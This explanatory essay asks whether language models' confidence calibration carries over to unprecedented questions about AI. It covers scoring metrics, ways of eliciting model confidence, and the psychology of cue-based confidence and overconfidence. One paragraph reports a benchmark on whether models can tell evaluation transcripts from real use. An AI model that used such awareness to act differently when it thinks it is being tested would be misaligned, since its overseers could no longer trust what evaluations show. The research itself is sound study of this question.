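# Does language-model confidence transfer from familiar questions to unprecedented questions about AI?

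## What are calibrated confidence and an unprecedented question?

In psychology and machine learning, confidence is the probability that a person or a language model assigns to an answer being correct. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. Researchers mostly test calibration on questions with known answers, and large models can do well on them. It is much less clear how well calibrated models are on questions with little or no precedent, which include many of the questions people have about AI.

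"Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?" is a question with plenty of precedent. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) used questions like this in *Probabilistic Mental Models* to study how people judge their own knowledge. The person picks a city and states a confidence between 50% and 100%. The experimenter looks up the populations, groups the answers by confidence and calculates the share that were correct at each level. The answer already existed when the question was asked, and there are hundreds of other pairs of cities to ask about.

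A language model's answer to "will I solve this task?" can't be checked in a reference book, so someone has to run the model on the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 Python programming tasks, asking each model for its chance of success and separately having it attempt the task. Such predictions can still be scored clearly, but the results apply only to one model under one set of conditions, so a newer version has to be tested again. The same model may also succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, therefore took the true value to be the fraction of a model's sampled answers that are correct.

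"Am I being tested or used?" is harder still, because the correct answer depends on how the question is interpreted. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment (ordinary use), and asked models to tell them apart. The researchers know where each transcript came from, but some tests consist of realistic professional work, so a request can come from a test and still appear to have an ordinary purpose. On two such benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, and over 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Li and colleagues accept that awareness of being evaluated has "no well-defined ground truth". Their deployment transcripts come from public collections, which are unlikely to match any company's real traffic.

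Finally, the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 has no answer key yet. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will survive to score the forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such forecasts impossible to evaluate. Waiting until 2100 would provide limited evidence because it yields only one outcome. A century without catastrophe would not greatly surprise someone who had put the risk at 0.01%, 3%, or even 30%.

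### Scoring a set of answers

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. It differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. A model that states 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly, but if half its answers are wrong, it is very poorly calibrated.

Suppose a model answers ten short factual questions. On five it states 100% confidence and gets four right. On the other five it states 30% confidence and gets two right. Overall, 60% of its answers are correct, and its mean confidence is 65%.

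Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the proportion correct, when the difference is positive. Here it is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. This figure is small only because the model's confidence was 20 points too high on the first five questions and 10 points too low on the rest, and these errors partly cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not let them cancel. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

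$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With the ten answers in two bins this gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

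The four correct answers at 100% add nothing to the sum, and the wrong one adds 1. At 30%, each correct answer adds 0.49 and each wrong one adds 0.09. The total is 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts ties as half, so chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. For these ten answers, the AUROC is 0.71.

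Now replace the model with one that gives the same ten answers and states 60% for every one of them.

| Measure | 100% on five, 30% on five | 60% on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.05 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The constant answer has perfect calibration and is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the same case with 70%, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it degenerate. The Brier score still comes out slightly in favour of the first model. An old result from weather forecasting explains why, by splitting the score into three parts:

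$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over bins. Resolution is the squared difference between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, also averaged over bins. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the error rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. The first model scores 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. For the constant model, reliability and resolution are both zero, so it scores 0.240.

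Real models come close to the constant case. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals on 842 questions, using small open models from the Qwen2.5 family that got 28% of them right. The confidence that the models stated in words had a better ECE (0.037) than a signal based on how often ten sampled answers agreed (0.070). But the agreement signal had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), because stated confidence, once calibrated, mostly stayed near the base rate. ECE also depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. For a third signal, it fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when Ghosh and colleagues used ten bins instead of fifteen.

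### Getting a number out of a model

People state their confidence when asked. A language model offers several places to look for it, and the numbers often disagree.

One place is the token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens:

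$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is awkward for free-form answers, because a model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" although both are right. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. Their largest models were well calibrated in that format across a wide range of tests.

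That result makes sense given how developers train models. In pretraining, a developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts it to reduce a penalty, which depends on how much probability it gave the token that actually came next. This pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations, human ratings or automatic checks to adjust the model until it follows instructions and gives answers that score well. This stage need not keep the probabilities close to any observed frequency, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that it harms calibration even where it raises accuracy. Some of the harm may be easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues restored fairly good calibration on several tests with one adjustment to how sharply the model concentrates its probabilities.

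Verbalized confidence is the probability that a model states in words or digits. A typical prompt, which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prints in full, shows the model a question and the model's own response, then asks for a number from 0 to 100. This method works on any subject, including the chance of an AI catastrophe, and needs no access to the model's internals. But the numbers bunch together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below one half.

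A model's expressed confidence also depends on how it is asked for. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the three formats ranged from slightly negative to 0.25. In the last format, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds. But models passed in 27% of the cases where they had put their confidence at 90 or higher.

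A third method combines the first two. The model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the researcher records the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this as P(True). They also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they would answer the question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know".

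A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than from its output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC was almost the same for both methods (0.756 and 0.758), but its probabilities were closer to the true frequencies. Training such a probe requires a set of questions with known answers, which is a drawback when the question of interest is unprecedented.

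Timing also matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50 when the researchers asked for it before the model solved the problem and 0.79 when they asked afterwards. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking of stated and token confidence can reverse depending on how they are measured, even when the answers stay the same. So a finding that a model "is calibrated" means little unless the method is given. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, so outside researchers have to supply most such findings for current models.

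### How new is a new question?

The mildest kind of novelty is a new mixture of familiar questions. Suppose the ten questions above were five on capitals, where the model is right 80% of the time, and five on rivers, where it is right 40% of the time. The model would have an ECE of zero if it assigned 80% confidence to capitals and 40% to rivers, or if it assigned 60% to everything. On a second quiz with nine river questions for every one on capitals, its accuracy drops to 44%. The separate confidences remain calibrated, but the uniform 60% is now overconfident by 16 points. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of calibration on another mixture unless the model also discriminates between the kinds of question in it.

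Calibration gets worse when the questions contain familiar cues whose meaning has changed. A cue is an observable feature used to infer something unobserved. For example, a city with a team in the top football league is usually larger than a city without one, and someone who has learned how often that holds (the cue's validity) can use it to set their confidence. If rich owners' money later brought small-town clubs into the league, the cue would look the same but be less reliable. Statisticians call this concept shift, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes it as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to.

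Here, an unprecedented question is one with no set of similar questions that have already been answered. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) posed questions of roughly this type to language models, such as whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. Its working rule was that the event resolves in 2027 or later and that comparable events are rare or absent. The rarity or absence of comparable events matters more than the resolution date. A forecast of the next election cannot be scored yet either, but there are many past elections to learn from. A model's first attempt at a wholly new kind of task may lack precedent even if its answer can be checked within hours.

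Having no similar cases is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves, because one can nearly always find something to compare with. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls superhuman artificial general intelligence (a machine that surpasses people across intellectual work generally) "in a real sense unprecedented" but still compares it with other cases, including species that died out after a more capable one arrived, dangerous inventions of the past, and product recalls. Depending on how one selects and combines these comparisons, the estimated chance of human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which Freitas-Groff regards as a rough starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such analogies carry no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The choice of comparison (the reference class)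 can change the estimate more than a thousandfold, and there is no set of resolved cases to settle that choice. Some possible outcomes may also be missing from everyone's list, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls radical uncertainty, a term from economics.

The three AI questions differ in how new they are. "Will I solve this task?" is often just a new mixture, at least for ordinary programming work. It can also involve changed cues, since much of the text a model learned from describes what older and weaker models could do. "Am I being tested or used?" depends heavily on cues that can change, because an artificial-looking request is no longer a reliable sign of a test once test designers use real work. The catastrophe question has no set of similar cases with known answers, or at best a disputed one.

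## How does confidence come from learned cues?

The cue about football teams and city size comes from a tradition that began with the study of perception. In the 1930s the psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted to know how people judge an object's size or distance from only indirect evidence, such as the image on the retina. He developed an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, in which pieces of evidence act as a lens between an object and the person judging it. Psychologists now use this lens model for many kinds of judgment. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, gives the examples of doctors assessing a disease and forecasters predicting tomorrow's weather.

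The lens has the criterion on one side, the judgment on the other, and cues in between. The criterion is the hidden state of the world that the judge wants to know, and the cues are imperfect signs of it. Each cue is related to the criterion to some degree, and the judge relies on it to some degree. People judge well when they rely most on the cues most strongly related to the criterion.

In a 1955 study, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, according to Kaufmann and colleagues.

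A correlation like that could be low because the cues are poor or because the judge uses them poorly. An equation from 1964 separates these possibilities. One fits two linear regressions on the same cues, the first predicting the criterion and the second predicting the judge's estimates. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with every cue, so the predicted part of one can't correlate with the remainder of the other. That leaves two sources of agreement between judgment and truth:

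$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- $G$ is the matching of weights. It is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the best linear rule.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the world, or how closely the best linear rule tracks the criterion.
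- $R_s$ is the consistency of the judge, or how closely a linear rule reproduces the judge's own estimates. It falls if the judge responds differently to the same cues on different days.
- $C$ is unmodelled agreement, the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that the linear rules miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded.

Suppose $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.7, $R_s$ is 0.8 and $C$ is 0.1. Achievement is then 0.504 + 0.043, or about 0.55. Perfect weights and perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.7, because that is the limit of linear prediction from the cues.

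The lens model explains accuracy better than it explains confidence. It measures achievement as the correlation between estimates and true values, which ignores the overall level of the estimates. Adding 20 points to every IQ estimate a psychologist made would leave their achievement unchanged. Explaining confidence also requires a rule for turning cues into a percentage.

### From a cue to a percentage

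Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed such a rule in 1991 as part of their theory of probabilistic mental models. It covers quick answers to two-option questions, not conclusions people reach after long reflection. For example, a West German student in the late 1980s might have been asked the earlier question about Heidelberg and Bonn.

The student tries direct memory first. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and that Bonn has more than 290,000 will answer with 100% confidence that Bonn is larger. Elementary logic sometimes works too. Someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can conclude that a car marked P comes from Portugal. But these methods settle only about 19% of general-knowledge questions, according to one estimate that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, and some of the memories are wrong.

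If the student can't answer from memory, they put the question into a reference class, here probably all German cities. The class determines which cues are useful. A team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league, is a good sign that a German city is large, but it doesn't help compare Hyderabad with Islamabad.

The student then tries cues in order of their validity. A cue is usable only if the student knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so the student moves on to other cues, such as being a state capital or having a shorter number-plate code. These don't separate the two cities either, but the student may eventually remember that Bonn is the national capital, which does.

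The search ends with the first usable cue. The student chooses the city that the cue favours and reports the cue's validity as confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = p(a \text{ is larger than } b \mid a \text{ has the feature, } b \text{ lacks it};\ R)$$

Here $R$ is the reference class. If no cue is usable, the student guesses and says 50%.

Validity here is a conditional probability, whereas Brunswik used correlations. A person can report a conditional probability directly as confidence. For the Bundesliga cue, Gigerenzer and colleagues took every pair of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had a team. The city with the team was larger in 91% of these pairs, so the cue's ecological validity was 0.91. A student who has learned this frequency will report 91% confidence whenever the cue decides the answer. Across all such pairs, 91% of the answers will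 be right, so the student is calibrated despite using only one fact about each city.

That result holds only if the student has learned the right frequency and the questions are a representative sample of the reference class. Suppose the second condition fails. Of 100 pairs of cities, 91 follow the football rule and nine break it, but a quiz writer who likes surprises keeps all nine exceptions and only 21 of the ordinary pairs. The student still says 91% but gets only 70% right. The student's reasoning hasn't changed, so the 21 points of overconfidence come entirely from the choice of questions.

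Quiz writers do choose questions this way. "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a good quiz question because almost everyone gets it wrong. Quiz writers don't ask about Berlin and Rome because the answer is too obvious. When Gigerenzer and colleagues reviewed the existing research on confidence in general knowledge, they found no study that had defined a reference class and drawn its questions from it at random.

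### Two experiments with German cities

They therefore ran one themselves, with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. For the representative set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 possible pairs. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students stated their confidence after each answer, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right.

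A second experiment had 97 new students and a new sample of 21 cities, which gave 210 pairs. This time the instructions told students that their confidence should be calibrated.

| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence, in points | Students' own estimate of the share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, selected set | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 | about 50% |
| First experiment, representative set | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 | about 53% |
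| Second experiment, selected set | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 | 52.0% |
| Second experiment, representative set | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 | 63.5% |

Overconfidence was large on the selected general-knowledge questions and almost absent on the representative city questions. This does not seem to be because people judge their own knowledge better when the subject is cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, item by item. On this matched set the students were overconfident again, with much the same calibration curve as on the general-knowledge questions.

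Two standard remedies for overconfidence did not help. Half the students were warned that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but they were no less confident than the others. Offering a prize for the best performance slightly raised confidence among students who had not been warned, but did not improve their answers.

An overconfidence score can be near zero even when the stated percentages are inaccurate, though. In the first experiment's representative set, students who said 100% were right 90.8% of the time, while at the low end of the scale they were right more often than they claimed. These errors cancelled in the average, as in the ten-question example earlier, but the ECE would not have been zero. The experiments support the prediction about average confidence much better than they support the idea that each stated percentage is an accurately learned frequency.

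### Why people judge a total differently

The theory's most original prediction is in the last column of the table. On the selected questions, students in the first experiment were overconfident about single answers, but their estimates of their total number of correct answers were off by only about one in 50. On the representative questions, their confidence in single answers matched their accuracy on average, but they underestimated their total by about nine in 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this gap between confidence in single answers and estimates of the total the confidence-frequency effect.

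Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the difference between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many they got right to a difference in reference class. A question about Bonn and Heidelberg makes people think of German cities. A question about how many of their last 50 answers were right makes them think of quizzes, so they rely on how well they usually do. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine expert whose friend often tests him with untypical bottles. The expert has good grounds for each guess but expects to be wrong more often than his confidence in each guess implies. If the friend secretly starts choosing bottles at random, the expert's confidence in each guess will be about right, but he will underestimate how many he gets right overall.

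The first experiment fits this account closely. The students expected to get about half the answers right on each set, but they got 53% right on one and 72% on the other. In the second experiment their expectations differed more between the sets, so they must have been using some other cue as well.

The second experiment tested whether the gap between students' confidence and their estimated frequency of correct answers arises because people use a percentage scale differently from a count. Some students estimated how many answers they had got right after every 50 questions, and others after every ten, five or two. After only two questions, students can still remember how confident they felt about each answer and use that as a cue to the total. With fewer questions per estimate, the gap shrank from 18.9 points to 6.9 on the selected set and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the representative one. A fixed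 difference in how people use the two scales would have produced the same gap regardless of the number of questions.

Interviews after the experiment were consistent with this. When asked what share of their 100%-confident answers were right, 67 of the 97 students gave a figure below 100%. Most explained that they had been certain of each answer when they gave it, but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which.

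But the two kinds of judgment are not completely separate. Sieck (2007) describes a study by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people became less overconfident after getting feedback on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test. Presumably they then expected more trick questions, so knowledge about the test can affect confidence in single answers.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), who are critics of the theory, accept the gap between the two judgments but reject the claim that confidence in a single case is itself a learned frequency. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* cites a study of psychology students who got 72% of their answers right. Their mean confidence in their answers was 81%, but they estimated that they had got 63% right. Kahneman and Tversky attribute such results to a difference between an inside view, in which people think about the particular case, and an outside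 view, in which they treat it as one of many similar cases. They say people tend to prefer the inside view and neglect statistics they know well.

### Strength, weight and the search for support

Hilton (2011) reports Griffin and Brenner's 2004 list of rival explanations for miscalibration, which includes optimism, a one-sided search for confirming evidence, reliance on impressions of the single case, and errors in putting a judgment into numbers.

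According to the confirmation account, people first choose an answer and then look for reasons to believe it. If so, making them write down a reason against their answer should reduce overconfidence. When Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried this in 1980, overconfidence fell by only one or two points, which was not statistically significant, and a replication found no effect, as Gigerenzer and colleagues point out. The theory Gigerenzer and colleagues propose predicts roughly no change, because the next cue that comes to mind is about as likely to support the answer as to oppose it.

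In *Decision Under Conflict*, Amos Tversky (1990) describes a stronger rival explanation that he developed with Dale Griffin. They distinguish the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the praise is and weight is how credible the writer is. They argue that people pay too much attention to strength, which would make them overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

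Suppose a coin is known to land on one side 60% of the time, and both sides are equally likely to be the favoured one. Four heads in five tosses and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that it favours heads. Both have three more heads than tails, so the odds in both cases are $(0.6/0.4)^3$ to 1, a probability of about 77%. But four out of five looks like much stronger evidence. In such experiments, people gave probabilities that were too high when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and too low when the sample was large and the proportion moderate.

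Griffin and Tversky also had pairs of students who had never met interview each other for five minutes, then predict their own and their partner's choices in a series of games where a player could cooperate or try to profit at the other's expense. Students were 84% confident in predictions about themselves and were right 81% of the time. They were 83% confident in predictions about their partners but were right only 68% of the time. This fits the idea that people form strong impressions from little evidence, but it doesn't rule out learned cues. Five minutes is hardly enough to learn which signs predict a stranger's behaviour, and Gigerenzer and colleagues expected calibration only in familiar environments. The coin experiments are harder for their account to explain, because participants had the evidence needed for the right answer in front of them.

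### Selection or difficulty?

Griffin and Tversky also objected that the selected questions in the city experiments were much harder than the representative ones. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions (the hard-easy effect), so difficulty alone might explain the results. The matched city questions can't separate the effects of selection and difficulty, because choosing them to be as hard as the general-knowledge questions made them both selected and difficult.

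A better test uses questions that are hard but drawn at random. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare US states on population, voting rates and education levels. Participants got 68%, 51% and 49% right, respectively, and were overconfident. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence. They add that it is often unclear which questions would be representative, for instance in politics or baseball.

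Defenders of the theory replied that the hard-easy effect is partly a product of measurement. Their argument builds on *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994), which shows how random error can make the same judgments look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the analysis. Suppose a judge feels 70% confident on half the questions and 90% confident on the other half, and is right that often on each half. When reporting a number, the judge errs by ten percentage points, up or down with equal chance. The answers marked 100% all come from the 90% group, so 90% of them are right, and the answers marked 60% all come from the 70% group, so 70% of them are right. The judge therefore appears overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, as in the representative city questions.

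*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) extends this to the hard-easy effect. On a question with two options, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so someone who is guessing can report too much confidence but not too little. Noise therefore makes people look overconfident on very hard questions. Because the scale ends at 100%, noise also makes people look underconfident on very easy ones.

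A second artefact comes from the way researchers calculate overconfidence. They use the proportion correct to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, so chance differences in which questions are chosen affect both. Suppose several groups have a true accuracy and confidence of 75%. A group that gets an unlucky set of questions scores 70%, so its questions look hard and its members look five points overconfident, while a group that gets a lucky set scores 80% and looks underconfident.

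Juslin and colleagues then reviewed the available studies with two-option general-knowledge questions, covering 95 selected sets and 35 representative ones. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the representative ones. Overconfidence therefore averaged nine points on the selected sets and one point on the representative ones. This is close to what the cue theory predicts, since choosing trickier questions should lower accuracy without changing confidence.

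To control for difficulty, they compared only question sets on which people got fewer than 70% right. Mean accuracy was 65% on both the selected and the representative sets, but overconfidence was ten points on the selected sets and five on the representative ones. Selection therefore mattered even at the same difficulty, though half the overconfidence remained with random sampling.

Juslin and colleagues attribute much of that remainder to the artefacts. In 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each ten-point fall in accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale and for the double use of accuracy cut this rise to 2.0 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up. They had also developed a similar theory, and their Swedish laboratory supplied nearly half of the representative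 sets, although its results did not differ significantly from the others.

*Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports a more direct test by one of the original theory's developers. One hundred students compared pairs of famous people, judging who was born earlier, which is fairly easy (as with Plato and Einstein), and who lived longer, which is hard. They got 73.5% of the easy questions right and 57.1% of the hard ones. Their overconfidence was 3.3 points on the easy questions and 5.2 on the hard ones, a much smaller difference than earlier research on the hard-easy effect had found.

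People are usually more overconfident on harder questions, but Ronis and Yates found the reverse in 1987. Their participants predicted basketball games less accurately than they answered general-knowledge questions, yet were less overconfident about the games. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that nobody can select future games for having surprising results. The 1987 result is good evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain overconfidence.

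The selection of questions doesn't fully explain overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky mention overconfidence in forecasts of recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where no quiz writer chose the cases. The cue theory can account for these if the forecasters had learned the wrong cue validities, but this explanation is post hoc unless someone has measured what they learned. Harvey (1997) also finds that some overconfidence survives fair sampling, and objects that the noise theorists seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain.

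Overconfidence also depends on the form of the question. Juslin and colleagues note that people are more overconfident when they give a range that probably contains some quantity than when they choose between two options. Moore and Healy distinguish between overestimating one's performance, overestimating one's rank among others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, and they find the last the most persistent. So the near-absence of overconfidence about German cities does not generalize to all human judgment.

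Researchers also disagree about whether overconfidence is an error. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that, for statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency, a percentage attached to a single answer can't be right or wrong. Kahneman and Tversky reply that experimenters normally told participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. A patient would also have reason to complain if a surgeon's "99% confident" predictions of full recovery came true only 75% of the time. Matching confidence to accuracy is the more useful standard for anyone who wants to act on a stated probability.

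### Do people learn the right frequencies?

The whole theory depends on people learning how often each cue is right, which is called its validity. Gigerenzer and colleagues admit that this is "a bold assumption". They support it with research showing that people often remember frequencies well and record them with little effort. They claim only that the validities people learn are about right on average across a group.

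Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment by Gluck and Bower as counterevidence to cue theory, which requires people to know conditional probabilities such as how often patients with a given symptom have a given disease. Participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients using four symptoms and learned the right answer after each case. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, participants estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, and their answers ignored the difference in how common the diseases were. They had seen the relevant frequencies but still got the conditional probabilities wrong.

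Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008), in *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that many of the theory's assumptions are questionable given the available data, and that several of the simple decision rules derived from it are psychologically implausible. Taken literally, the theory requires a lot of learning. The 65 German cities form 2,080 pairs, and a person would need to know how often each cue points to the larger city, but people don't learn geography by going through a list of pairs.

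Juslin and colleagues partly defend the theory. They concede that their review doesn't confirm the specific mechanism, including automatic learning of frequencies, but say that theories of this type can allow for imperfect learning. The effect of selecting questions requires only the weaker assumption that confidence roughly follows how reliable a person's inferences are in the environment where they learned them. The evidence for this assumption is fairly good, but the evidence that people search through ranked cues and read off a stored percentage is much weaker.

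Kahneman and Tversky also argue that people can't generally treat an event that is unique for the person judging it as a random draw from a known population. For example, the decision to have an operation or go to court depends on beliefs about a single case. People also reason from similarity, analogy and causes, which the theory leaves out.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had already listed the choice of reference class as an open problem, because most questions fit into more than one. Hoffrage later found that the choice matters even for questions about cities. Austrian students compared US cities drawn from either the 75 largest or the 32 largest. Students given random pairs were right 72.3% of the time with the larger class and 61.5% with the smaller one, where paired cities are closer in rank on average and the cues are less reliable. Yet mean confidence rose from 70.7% with the larger class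 to 73.6% with the smaller one, perhaps because the biggest cities are more familiar. Overconfidence was therefore −1.6 points with the larger class and 12.1 with the smaller one, although both groups had answered random samples on the same subject. The students didn't realise that the validity of their cues depended on the size of the class, and Hoffrage adds that Gigerenzer and colleagues hadn't noticed it either when they published their theory.

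## What does cue theory predict for a question without precedent?

Cue theory makes a definite prediction about new environments. Suppose a judge answers each question from a single cue and reports the cue's learned validity as confidence. Cue $i$ decides a share $q_i$ of the new questions. The judge has learned that answers based on it are right with probability $v_i$, its cue validity. In the new environment they are right with probability $e_i$, its ecological validity there. Mean confidence is then $\sum q_i v_i$, the proportion correct is $\sum q_i e_i$, and the calibration gap is the difference:

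$$\text{gap} = \sum_i q_i\,(v_i - e_i)$$

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative gap is underconfidence. The formula has no term for how hard or strange the questions are, so difficulty and strangeness matter only if a cue works better or worse than the judge has learned to expect.

Changing the mixture of questions alone therefore leaves the gap at zero, because it changes only the shares $q_i$. This is why the separate confidences for capitals and rivers still worked when the quiz changed.

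This works only if the judge has learned each cue's validity correctly. Someone who overrates one cue by ten points and underrates another by ten has no average gap between confidence and accuracy if they use each cue for half the questions. They are overconfident by eight points on average if they use the overrated cue for nine questions in ten and the underrated cue for the rest.

A change in a cue's validity creates a gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a student learned that the football cue is right 91% of the time and now uses it in a country where it is right 60% of the time. If the cue decides every question, the student will be 91% confident but 60% accurate, which is 31 points of overconfidence.

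### Features the judge ignores

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out exactly when calibration survives a change in the mixture. They study covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others less so, while the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. Let $X$ be everything about a question that bears on the answer, and let $s$ be a level of confidence. Answers given with confidence $s$ are right equally often in the old and new environments if and only if

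$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(\text{correct}\mid X)\,\big|\,s\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(\text{correct}\mid X)\,\big|\,s\bigr]$$

The average true chance of being right must stay the same among the questions that receive a given confidence, but the questions may otherwise look quite different. In one of their examples, the typical input moves from −0.5 to +0.5 and the calibration error doesn't change, because confidence and the true probabilities are both symmetrical around zero.

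The condition fails easily when $X$ includes something the judge ignores. Suppose some football clubs grew through local support and others are in the league because of a rich owner. The cue picks the larger city 95% of the time for the first kind and 55% of the time for the second. If the first kind made up 90% of the pairs a student learned from, the cue's overall validity was 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91. In a quiz where only one pair in eight involves a club with local roots, the cue is right in 0.125 × 0.95 + 0.875 × 0.55 = 0.60 of the pairs.

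Each kind of club still predicts city size as well as before. But a student who knows only whether a city has a team will still say 91% and be overconfident by 31 points, as if the cue's validity had changed. A student who can tell the two kinds of club apart will say 95% for one and 55% for the other, so the change in mixture is harmless. Whether a shift is harmless therefore depends partly on what the judge pays attention to. The quiz writer who kept the surprising pairs of cities also selected on something the student couldn't see.

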